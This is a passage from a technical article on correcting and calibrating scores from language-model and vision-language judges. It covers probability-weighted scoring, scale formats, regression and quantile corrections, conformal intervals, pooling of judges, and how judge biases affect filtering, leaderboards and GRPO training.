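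In the full method, α varies with the raw score so that the bell curve counts for more near the ends of the scale. The published formula for α can't be exactly what the team ran. With digits from 0 to 9, it makes α almost zero for every raw digit except 4 and 5, which would put nearly all the probability back on the written digit. Setting α to 0.5 for every raw score is easier to reproduce, and Inoue and colleagues report that it reduces accuracy only slightly.

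They also write that DISCODE can't be used with closed models, because it needs the model's internal features. But the closed form depends on those features only through the digit probabilities, so an interface that returns those probabilities should be enough. Google's interface gave Kumar and colleagues the 20 most probable tokens, and a score digit was missing from that list for fewer than 0.5% of the answers.

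To test the method, Inoue and colleagues built MCEval, a benchmark of 6,000 images in six styles, including photographs, paintings, quick doodles and infographics. Three people compared two captions for each image, and the team replaced any image on which the three did not agree. With LLaVA-Next-72B as the judge, these were the shares of pairs in which the better caption got the higher score:

| Score used | Correct choices |
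|---|---|
| Written score | 61.6% |
| Plain expected score | 82.5% |
| DISCODE, α fixed at 0.5 | 83.0% |
| DISCODE | 83.6% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from averaging, and the bell curve adds about one point. Written scores probably do so badly because ties count as errors, which would explain why some models did worse than chance on some styles. Across ten models, DISCODE's lead over plain averaging ranged from 0 to 4.1 points.

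### Do human scores have a single peak?

Inoue and colleagues justify the bell curve by arguing from the central limit theorem that human scores tend to follow a normal distribution. But the theorem applies to averages, not individual scores. If half of a large group gives an answer a 1 and the other half a 5, the group's average will be very close to 3 and its sampling error will follow a bell curve, but the individual scores will still all be 1s and 5s.

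In a footnote, they concede that human scores can split into two extremes but say this is rare when people judge quality. It may be rare for captions, but it seems more likely when an answer depends on one easily missed detail, such as a misread number in a chart. Raters who notice the mistake give a 1, and the others give a 5.

Suppose a judge rating such an answer gives 45% to the score 1 and 55% to the score 5. The plain expected score is 3.2. DISCODE with α = 0.5 returns 5.0, because the bell curve around 5 leaves the 1 with almost no weight. Swapping the two probabilities would change the plain score to 2.8 and DISCODE's to 1.0. A small change in the probabilities would move DISCODE's score across the whole scale, so the method could make a polarised judge more polarised. It also doesn't correct central tendency, since the curve is centred on whatever digit the judge wrote.

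MCEval could not reveal these problems because it records only which caption is better, not how good each one is, and because dropping images without a consensus removed many cases where opinions might split.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a narrower use for the bell curve. On a 9-point scale, GPT-4o's probabilities already had close to a single peak, so there was little to smooth. On a 99-point scale, they had many peaks because the model favoured multiples of 5. Smoothing out a preference for round numbers is reasonable, but a second peak can also reflect real uncertainty, and the probabilities alone don't show which it is. When judges scored each response separately on MT-Bench, the spread of their probabilities correlated only weakly with human disagreement (rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.24).

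### Which scale to ask for

Inoue and colleagues also compared four scale formats with the same model. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100) with expert ratings of the captions in Flickr8k-Expert:

| Scale in the prompt | Written score | Plain expected score | DISCODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 54.4 |
| 0 to 9 | 21.4 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| A to E | 29.2 | 53.8 | 54.4 |
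| 0.0 to 1.0 | 32.2 | 55.7 | 56.1 |

They conclude that finer scales improve the correlation and recommend 0.0 to 1.0. They suggest this format beats 0 to 9 because the decimal point always comes just before the digit, which may make the probabilities more stable. But the format matters far less once scores are averaged over the token probabilities. The gap between the best and worst formats is 10.8 points for written scores, 3.2 for plain expected scores and 1.7 for DISCODE. On MCEval, DISCODE did equally well with 1 to 5 and 0.0 to 1.0.

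Using the written score on a very fine scale is a poor substitute for averaging scores by their token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 to 99 levels, the share of RewardBench pairs in which GPT-4o's written scores tied rose from 17% to 20%, while ties between rounded expected scores fell from 16% to 3%.

No single range is best for every judge. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that text judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and model, and each range came first at least once. Choosing the range on a separate set of labelled items worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10. In an audit of scoring bias, there is good reason to keep the scale that people used, because converting scores from another scale can change their spread. These comparisons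 measure agreement or ordering, so they don't show which format reduces central tendency or polarisation.

### When the interface returns no probabilities

When an interface returns only text, an auditor can sample the score several times and average the results. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, this average approaches the expected score. A lower temperature gives more weight to the most probable digit, so at 0.7 the average for answer A in the first table would approach 4.1 instead of 3.8.

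*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used text judges and sampled ten scores per response at temperature 0.7. At least 20% of the ratings differed from the most frequent score for the same response, so a single sampled score is unreliable.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the precision required, because the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the samples divided by the square root of their number. Answer A's probabilities have a standard deviation of 1.36 points, so ten samples give a standard error of 0.43 and 64 samples give 0.17. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 190 samples. Reading the probabilities takes one call per answer, whereas *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 calls for each candidate solution to a mathematics problem. At that rate, scoring all of MLLM-as-a-Judge would take about 366,000 calls,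 each with an image and possibly a long analysis.

When a judge reasons before scoring, though, the token probabilities depend on the analysis it happened to write, and repeated sampling also captures the variation between analyses. Suppose 60% of a judge's possible analyses of an answer lead to a 5 and 40% lead to a 2, and the judge is almost certain of the score by the end of each one. The probabilities after a single analysis would give an expected score close to 5 or close to 2, while averaging over many analyses would give 3.8. So even where an interface returns probabilities, it is worth sampling a few dozen items repeatedly to see how much the score depends on the analysis.

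## Correcting scores with human labels

An auditor who has human labels for some of the items can use them to correct the judge's scores on the rest, without changing the judge or its prompt. But the correction is based only on the judge's score. Phi-4 gave a 4 to about 2,800 of the answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge, and the human labels of those answers are distributed much like the labels of the whole benchmark. Any rule that replaces a 4 with another number gives all of those answers the same new score, so it can't separate the bad ones from the excellent ones.

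The matrices show how much each score is worth. This is the average human label of the answers that received it:

| Judge's score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

The average human label is only 1.5 to 1.8 points higher for outputs that a judge scores 5 than for those it scores 1, depending on the judge. For Phi-4, the average human label differs by 0.16 points between outputs scored 4 and those scored 5.

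These averages apply only to this mix of answers. If the label shares were reversed, so that 23% of answers were labelled 1 and 11% were labelled 5, the answers that Phi-4 scored 4 would have an average label of 2.82 instead of 3.64, even if Phi-4 scored the answers within each label group as before.

### Two straight-line corrections

The simplest way to correct a spread that is too narrow or too wide is to stretch or shrink the scores until their mean and standard deviation match those of the human labels:

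matched score = human mean + (score − judge mean) × (human SD / judge SD)

Linear regression, which predicts the human label from the score, adds one factor:

predicted label = human mean + (score − judge mean) × (human SD / judge SD) × correlation

Because the correlation is well below 1 for all three judges, the regression pulls every score towards the human mean:

| Score | Phi-4, matched | Phi-4, predicted | Gemini, matched | Gemini, predicted |
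|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.52 | 1.55 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.88 | 2.34 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 3.96 | 4.70 | 4.01 |

The mean squared errors follow from the correlations and standard deviations:

| Correction | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.96 | 2.35 |
| Match the mean only | 1.84 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
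| Match the mean and spread | 1.94 | 2.26 | 1.76 |
| Linear regression | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Give every answer the human mean | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Matching the spread helps Gemini, whose scores were too far apart, but increases Phi-4's errors. Phi-4's scores were already more spread out than their weak correlation with the human labels justifies, and stretching them amplifies the noise along with the signal. Clipping the corrected scores to the 1–5 scale would lower the error to about 2.08, which is still worse than no correction. For LLaVA-Critic, which is mainly lenient, subtracting 0.38 from every score works better than also matching the spread.

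The last row shows the squared error from giving every answer a 3.43 without reading it. All three judges have larger errors than this without a correction, and regression is the only correction that gives a smaller error.

Regression suits tasks where larger errors matter more, such as estimating the quality of individual answers. It is useless for finding answers that deserve a 5, because no corrected score goes above about 4. Matching the spread suits tasks where the scores have to resemble human ones, such as preparing a report that also contains human ratings. Even then, the spread ratio can be misleading. After the correction, Phi-4's ratio is exactly 1, but 49% of its answers still have the same score.

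### Quantile mapping

To correct the whole distribution rather than two summary figures, an auditor can match ranks. A score at the 30th percentile of the judge's scores becomes the human score at the 30th percentile of the labels. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write the rule as:

corrected score = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(score))

*F*ⱼ is the share of the judge's scores at or below the given score, and *F*ₕ⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share of labels at or below it.

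This rule works badly on a five-point scale because many answers share the same score. About 86% of Phi-4's scores are 4 or lower, but only 77% of the human labels are, so applying the formula literally turns every 4 into a 5. Phi-4 would then give a 5 to 63% of the answers. Using the midpoint of each score's percentile range avoids this, but leaves all of Phi-4's scores unchanged.

Reproducing the human distribution would require splitting the 4s, turning 17% into 3s and 19% into 5s. Choosing these answers at random, and splitting the other scores the same way, would match the human histogram exactly but raise the mean squared error from 1.96 to about 2.35 and reduce exact matches from 34% to 31%. People would have given a 5 to only about 35% of the answers scored 5 after the split. Expected scores, computed from the token probabilities, are a better way to choose which answers to change,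 provided they differ enough between answers that received the same digit.

Gemini gains more from quantile mapping. Even with random splitting, its mean squared error falls from 2.35 to about 1.83.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on five text datasets with five-point scales, fitting each on part of the data and testing it on a held-out 30%. Quantile mapping reduced the median absolute error by 31% and the median earth mover's distance from the human distribution by 28%. These gains are larger than the matrices suggest for Phi-4 or LLaVA-Critic. The text judges' scores also correlated somewhat more strongly with the human labels, with a median rank correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.29 to 0.45 for the three vision-language judges.

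### Monotone regression

Linear regression assumes that each step on the judge's scale corresponds to the same change in the human label. Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, requires only that a higher score never gets a lower prediction. It starts from the average human label at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose averages are in the wrong order. If 30 answers scored 2 had an average human label of 3.2, and 60 answers scored 3 had an average of 3.0, both scores would be corrected to 3.07, the average over all 90 answers.

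The averages in the first table already rise from top to bottom for all three judges, so they are also the fitted values of the monotone regression. Its squared error is at most 0.01 lower than the straight line's, so uneven steps contribute little to these judges' errors.

Monotone regression also narrows the range of scores. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the median absolute error by 26% but worsened the match to the human distribution by about 9%. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used monotone regression to correct three language-model judges that had rated diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The correction removed the average difference but compressed the range. The study attributes this compression to the ceiling at 5, which probably contributed, but regression would have narrowed the scores even without it.

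The squeezing does not harm estimates of a batch's average quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that monotone regression exactly preserves the mean human label of the sample used to fit it.

Monotone regression and quantile mapping can create ties between answers but cannot reverse their order. Subasic and colleagues found that the median rank correlation was the same before and after correction. So these methods cannot help a judge that ranks answers badly.

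Correction methods need relatively few labels. Stopping after 200 labelled examples gave errors about 5% to 6% above the lowest in each run, and roughly equal to the errors after all the data. The number of labels mattered less than whether one rubric applied to every item. On BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, no method worked well. An auditor should therefore fit a separate correction for each judge, prompt and rubric.

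### Estimating the share of bad answers

Often nobody needs a corrected score for each answer, only the share of bad answers in a batch. Let a bad answer be one that people would score 1 or 2, and suppose the judge flags an answer by giving it a 1 or 2. The judge flags some of the bad answers (its catch rate) and some of the others (its false-alarm rate), so:

flagged share = bad share × catch rate + (1 − bad share) × false-alarm rate

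Solving for the unknown gives:

bad share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the denominator must not be zero. It is zero when a judge flags good and bad answers equally often, and an auditor then can't use the flags to estimate the share of each.

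A small denominator also causes trouble, because the formula divides every error by it. The last column of this table assumes that 30% of a very large batch is bad and that the auditor estimated the two rates from 100 bad answers and 100 others:

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | 95% interval for the bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 37% | 8% | 0.29 | ±16 points |
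| Phi-4 | 35% | 13% | 0.22 | ±24 points |
| Gemini | 70% | 27% | 0.43 | ±15 points |

Labelling 200 random answers from the batch and ignoring the judge would give an interval of about ±6 points. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat direct labelling. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was good enough. The correction is still worthwhile if the auditor measures the rates once and reuses them on many batches.

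An alternative called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the direct estimate and adjusts it:

estimate = share of bad answers in the labelled sample + *λ* × (flagged share of the batch − flagged share of the labelled sample)

The weight *λ* shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this method therefore degrades much more gently. The gains are small, but a weak judge does little damage. In the example above, 200 labels with Gemini as the judge would be as useful as about 240 labels without a judge, and 200 labels with Phi-4 would be as useful as about 214.

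### All five shares at once

The same reasoning extends to the full confusion matrix. The judge's overall distribution is the average of the matrix rows, weighted by the unknown label shares, so an auditor can solve five equations for the five shares. This is called inverting the matrix.

With Phi-4's matrix the result is wildly unstable. Suppose Phi-4 scored a new batch with exactly the same mix of answers, but by chance gave 1% more 2s and 1% fewer 3s. In a batch of 1,000 answers, a deviation of this size would be ordinary. Inversion would then give these shares:

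| Human label | True share | Estimate by inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −1% |
| 2 | 12% | 46% |
| 3 | 22% | −7% |
| 4 | 31% | 41% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |

This happens because Phi-4's row for label 2 is almost the average of its rows for labels 1 and 3, with no cell more than three percentage points away. Phi-4 would give nearly the same distribution of scores to a batch of answers labelled 2 as to an even mix of 1s and 3s, so a tiny change in the scores can switch the corrected result from one to the other.

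Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023) note in *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* that a plain inverse may not give valid shares. They instead search only among valid distributions and penalise jagged ones, in which a score's share differs sharply from the average of its two neighbours' shares. Physicists use similar methods to reconstruct distributions from telescope data. The penalised methods gave better estimates than existing ones on product reviews and telescope data.

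The penalty assumes that real distributions are smooth. This assumption fits MLLM-as-a-Judge, whose labels score 0.006 on Bunse and colleagues' measure of jaggedness, but it fits Polaris poorly. Polaris's estimated mix of 63.5% 1s and 2% 2s scores about 0.10, higher than any of the 28 product-review categories that Bunse and colleagues examined (0.007 to 0.037). Smoothing would make the estimate less accurate for captions like these, so merging the scores into two groups is safer.

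### New items, new error rates

Inversion has an advantage over regression when the label shares change. In a batch with the shares reversed, the average human label would be 2.57 and Phi-4's average score would be 3.30. The regression fitted on the original answers would move that score further from the human average, to 3.35, because it estimates the average human label for answers with a given score, which depends on the label shares. Inversion relies only on how the judge scores answers with each human label. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that it stays unbiased when the label shares change, while the other corrections they tested, including basic prediction-powered inference, do not.

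But this correction works only if the rows of the matrix stay the same, and they can change a great deal with the task. LLaVA-Critic catches 37% of bad answers on MLLM-as-a-Judge and nearly all bad captions on Polaris. On Polaris it gives a 1 or 2 to about 70% of the captions, assuming the label mix estimated earlier. An auditor who corrected that figure with the rates from MLLM-as-a-Judge would conclude that 215% of the captions are bad. That result is obviously impossible, but a smaller change in the rows would produce a wrong figure that looks believable.

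Fiedler gives an example from biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true value.

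*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) observes that labelling more of the old items would narrow the corrected interval, but that the correction would still assume the error rates carry over to new items. Checking that assumption requires some labels from the new items. Correction also fails if the judge never gives the relevant score. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in one set of conversations, so no reweighting could recover the true defect rate.

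### Conformal intervals

Instead of replacing a score with another number, conformal prediction puts a range around it. A basic version works as follows:

1. Collect human labels for items like those the judge will score, and divide them into two parts.
2. On one part, train a small model to predict the human label from the judge's output. Kumar and colleagues used the logarithms of the five score-token probabilities.
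3. On the other part, measure how far each prediction is from the human label, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. For 90% coverage with *n* errors, take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors this is the 90th.
5. For a new item, add this error to the prediction and subtract it. If the prediction is 3.4 and the 90th error is 1.3, the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.7.

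This works because the error on a new item of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen error. The guarantee holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the judge is bad, though a bad judge produces wide intervals.

Kumar and colleagues tried eight ways of building the intervals. The basic one gave LLaVA-Critic an average width of 3.23 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Their preferred method, R2CCP, predicts a whole distribution of possible labels for each answer and keeps its most likely stretch. It covered the human label for 90.0% of the answers with an average width of 3.05 points, or 76% of the distance from 1 to 5. (They report 61% because they divide by 5 rather than 4.)

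To see what the judge contributes, compare these intervals with one that ignores it. The interval from 2 to 5 contains 88.8% of the human labels and is 3 points wide. Widening it to the whole scale for a few answers chosen at random raises its coverage to any level needed:

| Judge | Coverage | Average width | Width without a judge, at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 90.0% | 3.05 | 3.11 |
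| Phi-4 | 89.1% | 3.13 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | 89.8% | 2.85 | 3.09 |

Phi-4's intervals are wider than those computed without a judge. LLaVA-Critic's are only 2% narrower, and Gemini's are 8% narrower despite its polarised scores.

The labels are whole numbers, so Kumar and colleagues also report intervals that end on whole scores. Their published formula rounds the ends inwards, but the intervals became wider, so their code must round outwards. For LLaVA-Critic, rounding raised coverage to 98.1% and the average width to 3.60, compared with a width of 3.83 without a judge. They report that the rounded intervals contain the human label in 97.8% of cases where the judge's own score was wrong, but 69% of these intervals run from 1 to 5 and so would contain any possible label.

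The 90% guarantee is an average over all answers, and it can hide poor coverage of the rare ones. These are LLaVA-Critic's results by human label, before rounding:

| Human label | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% |
| 2 | 86.9% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 92.4% |

Nearly half the intervals for the worst answers, those with label 1, exclude the true label. Only 11% of answers have this label, so a method can miss many of them and still reach 90% coverage overall. An auditor who uses the intervals to catch bad answers should therefore check coverage for answers with label 1 separately. Rounding the intervals outwards raised coverage for these answers to 88.9%, but their average interval was then 3.75 points wide.

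Setting the threshold separately for different kinds of task makes the intervals more useful. Before rounding, the average width of LLaVA-Critic's intervals ranged from 2.08 points for judging picture aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics. When Kumar and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by difficulty, the rounded intervals for the easy group shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points and still covered 97.5% of the labels. Intervals for the hard group grew slightly, and their coverage improved from 96.7% to 98.2%.

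Some conformal methods return a set of scores that need not be adjacent. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced the approach for text judges that Kumar and colleagues extended. It recommends intervals because a set such as {1, 5} is hard to interpret. That is sensible for most answers, but some deserve a 5 unless one number in them is wrong, in which case they deserve a 1. For these answers, the set {1, 5} describes the situation better than an interval from 1 to 5 and shows a reviewer that there is something specific to check.

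### Pooling several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges seems a natural way to cancel their biases, particularly when one bunches its scores and another polarises them. The average does have a more moderate mean shift. For the three judges here it would be +0.14. But averaging also narrows the spread. If *k* judges have the same standard deviation and each pair of them has a correlation of *c*:

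SD of the average = SD of one judge × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) / *k*)

Pooling three judges with a correlation of 0.5 shrinks the spread by 18%. For three judges as polarised as Gemini, the spread ratio would fall from 1.27 to 1.04, so their polarisation would appear to be corrected. For three judges like Phi-4, it would fall from 0.84 to 0.69, making their central tendency look worse.

The average of the three judges' scores can rank answers better than Gemini's scores alone if the judges make different enough mistakes. Its slope is the average of the three slopes, 0.41, which is lower than Gemini's 0.58, so it can correlate better with people's scores only if its spread is much narrower than Gemini's. From the published figures, it would beat Gemini's correlation of 0.46 only if the judges' scores correlated with one another at less than about 0.62 on average. Checking this would require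 all three judges' scores for each answer.

Judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges on a text-classification task. By the formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), nine such judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

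Weak judges can also make a pool less accurate. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* had GPT-4o write a final assessment after reading the reviews of several video judges, and found that mixing reliable and unreliable judges did not necessarily improve the result. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the rank correlation with people on one set of summaries was 0.64 for a fixed jury, 0.69 for the best single judge, and 0.70 for a jury chosen separately for each item. On a second set, the fixed jury and the best single judge both reached 0.68, while the jury chosen for each item reached 0.63.

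Kumar and colleagues pooled the judges' score-token probabilities instead of their scores. When they trained the conformal method on all fifteen probabilities, five from each judge, the average interval was 3.14 points wide, compared with 3.02 for Gemini with LLaVA-Critic and 2.85 for Gemini alone. They conclude that one strong judge is preferable to several weaker ones. However, the wider intervals may be due more to the training than to the judges. A model that gave no weight to LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 would have done as well as Gemini alone, so theirs must have learned spurious patterns from the extra inputs, as they also suspect. It had only about 2,900 labelled answers to learn from. A linear regression on the three written scores has just four numbers to estimate and might avoid the problem. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which uses text judges, instead builds a separate interval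 for each one.

An auditor who pools judges should first remove each judge's mean shift, so that replacing one judge doesn't move the average. A regression on human labels can then set the weights, and it will give little weight to a judge that adds nothing. Any correction for spread has to come last and be fitted to the pooled scores, because averaging narrows the distribution and corrections fitted to the separate judges no longer match it.

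## Choosing between absolute scores, rankings and pairwise comparisons

People usually use a judge's scores to decide something, such as which answers to publish or which of two models is better. Central tendency and score polarisation harm some of these decisions much more than others, and a few can be made without absolute scores.

### Pass marks and data filters

Suppose a developer publishes every answer that scores at least 4. The matrices for MLLM-as-a-Judge give these results per 100 answers for Phi-4, which bunches its scores on 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which polarises them:

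| Pass mark | People pass | Phi-4 passes | People agree | Gemini passes | People agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 63 | 40 | 54 | 38 |
| 5 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 41 | 15 |

At a pass mark of 4, Gemini wrongly passes 16 answers and wrongly fails 16, so it passes as many as people do. Phi-4 wrongly passes 23 and wrongly fails 14. Giving a 5 to an answer that deserves a 4 doesn't count as an error, because both scores pass.

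Both biases distort pass rates when the pass mark is 5. Raising the mark from 4 to 5 cuts Phi-4's pass rate from 63% to 14%, because almost half of its scores are 4s. At 5, Gemini passes nearly twice as many answers as people do. A one-point error hardly affects an average, but it can reverse a pass/fail decision, which matters most in uses such as clinical screening.

Filtering training data at a fixed score has the same problem. Discarding every answer that scores 1 or 2 would remove 24% of the answers using the human labels, 18% using Phi-4's scores and 37% using Gemini's. A developer can avoid this by keeping a fixed share of the data instead. The next table shows what people thought of the answers in each judge's top quarter, with ties broken at random:

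| Top quarter chosen by | People gave 4 or 5 | People gave 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 66% | 18% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 71% | 11% |
| Gemini | 75% | 8% |

Phi-4 gives too few 5s to fill the quarter, so the rest has to come from its many 4s. Gemini gives too many 5s, but its selection is still the best of the three. Polarisation does little harm when only the order of the answers matters.

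### Averages on a leaderboard

If a judge treats all models' answers alike, the gap between two models' average judge scores is roughly the gap in their average human scores multiplied by the slope. A human gap of 0.20 points becomes about 0.05 points with Phi-4 as the judge and 0.12 with Gemini. The models stay in the same order, but the leaderboard understates the differences between them.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harder to detect, because a judge with a narrow spread also has less random variation in its averages. The spread ratio cancels out, and only the correlation with human labels remains. For a gap to be twice its standard error, each model needs about this many answers:

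8 × (human SD / (correlation × human gap))²

For a gap of 0.20, that is about 320 answers with human labels, 1,500 with Gemini's scores and 3,500 with Phi-4's.

More answers don't help if the judge favours one model's style, as Shih and colleagues' judge may have done. Changing the judge can also distort scores more than either bias does. On this benchmark, LLaVA-Critic scores the same answers 0.43 points higher on average than Gemini does, so the same judge should score every model on a leaderboard.

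### The ranking-scoring gap

Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge can put answers in the right order and still give them unreliable scores. They measure this for each task by comparing the correlation with the width of the conformal intervals:

ranking-scoring gap = |correlation| − (1 − interval width / 4)

A positive gap is supposed to mean that the judge ranks better than it scores. Their main example contrasts LLaVA-Critic's results on ChartQA, which has questions about charts, with those on WIT, whose images come from Wikipedia:

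| Task | Correlation | Interval width | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.51 | 3.08 | +0.28 |
| WIT | 0.16 | 2.38 | −0.24 |

ChartQA has the highest correlation of the 14 tasks, yet its intervals cover 77% of the scale. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison for tasks like this, though they did not test it.

The gap is hard to interpret alone. It is 0 both for a perfect judge, with a correlation of 1 and a width of 0, and for a useless one, with a correlation of 0 and a width of 4. Phi-4's correlation on questions about infographics is only 0.16, yet its positive gap there would make it a strong ranker. Even LLaVA-Critic's correlation of 0.51 on ChartQA is modest. If the scores roughly followed normal distributions, LLaVA-Critic would order about 67% of random pairs correctly on ChartQA and 55% on WIT.

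The contrast may also come from the answers rather than from the judge. Correlation depends on how varied the items are, since it is easier to rank a mix of terrible and excellent answers than a set of good ones. More varied items also have wider intervals. After a straight-line prediction from the judge's score, the remaining error has this standard deviation:

human SD × √(1 − correlation²)

This error is 0.86 times the human standard deviation on ChartQA and 0.99 times on WIT. If interval width is proportional to the error, the whole contrast could be explained by ChartQA's labels having a standard deviation about 1.5 times that of WIT's. That is plausible, because chart answers are often plainly right or wrong, and the standard deviations can be checked using the released human scores.

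*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that variety among the test answers can strongly affect a judge's correlation with reference scores. A text judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when the test included deliberately unhelpful answers, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary answers apart.

### Choosing among answers to the same question

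The correlations for ChartQA and WIT are calculated across answers to different questions. A developer who wants the best of four answers to the same question needs the judge to rank those answers correctly, which is a harder test.

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four ordinary answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, then compared those scores with the dataset's reference scores, which Landesberg treats as a stand-in for true quality. The overall correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. With each prompt's average removed, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing GPT-5's top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. On a sample of 500 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation also fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

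Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. A five-point scale offers even fewer values. The matrices show how often the vision-language judges would order two answers correctly, assuming that they score each answer independently:

| People gave | Phi-4 right | Tied | Wrong | Gemini right | Tied | Wrong |
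|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 48% | 29% | 24% | 65% | 19% | 17% |
| 4 and 5 | 42% | 38% | 21% | 37% | 38% | 25% |

Gemini is clearly better at separating a fair answer from a good one. But when both answers are good, the two judges give tied scores equally often, with Phi-4's ties mostly at 4 and Gemini's mostly at 5. Polarisation therefore causes as many ties as bunching does among good answers, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between.

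Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can recover some of the information lost in its scores. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to choose one answer or declare a tie, ties fell from 60% to 4% of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Where GPT-5's scores had tied but the reference scores differed, its direct choice was right 79% of the time.

The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a stricter test with four candidates, GPT-4.1-mini did worse when it compared every answer with every other than when it scored each one, and so did GPT-5 in a small trial. An auditor should therefore test pairwise judging with the number of candidates the judge will compare in actual use.

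### What near-equal scores do to training

Developers often train image generators with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator makes several images for one prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The size of the push depends on each image's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group SD

Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, and neither does stretching them, so a uniformly severe judge is harmless here. But dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial difference look as important as a large one. Here are four possible groups of eight images:

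| Seven images score | The eighth scores | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.65 |
| 4.00 | 4.01 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last group, the judge provides no guidance. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the equivalent result for text reasoning, where a constant judge score adds nothing to the ranking within a group. The third group is more dangerous because the generator learns from what is probably noise. Replacing the judge's written digit with an expected score computed from the token probabilities breaks ties, but it can also turn a harmless group of equal 4s into a group like the third.

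In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with reward models that give fine-grained scores. With HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. They also tested a version that calculated win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. The results below are from their own benchmark, UniGenBench, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images match their prompts:

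| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates calculated from those scores | 64.3 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 |

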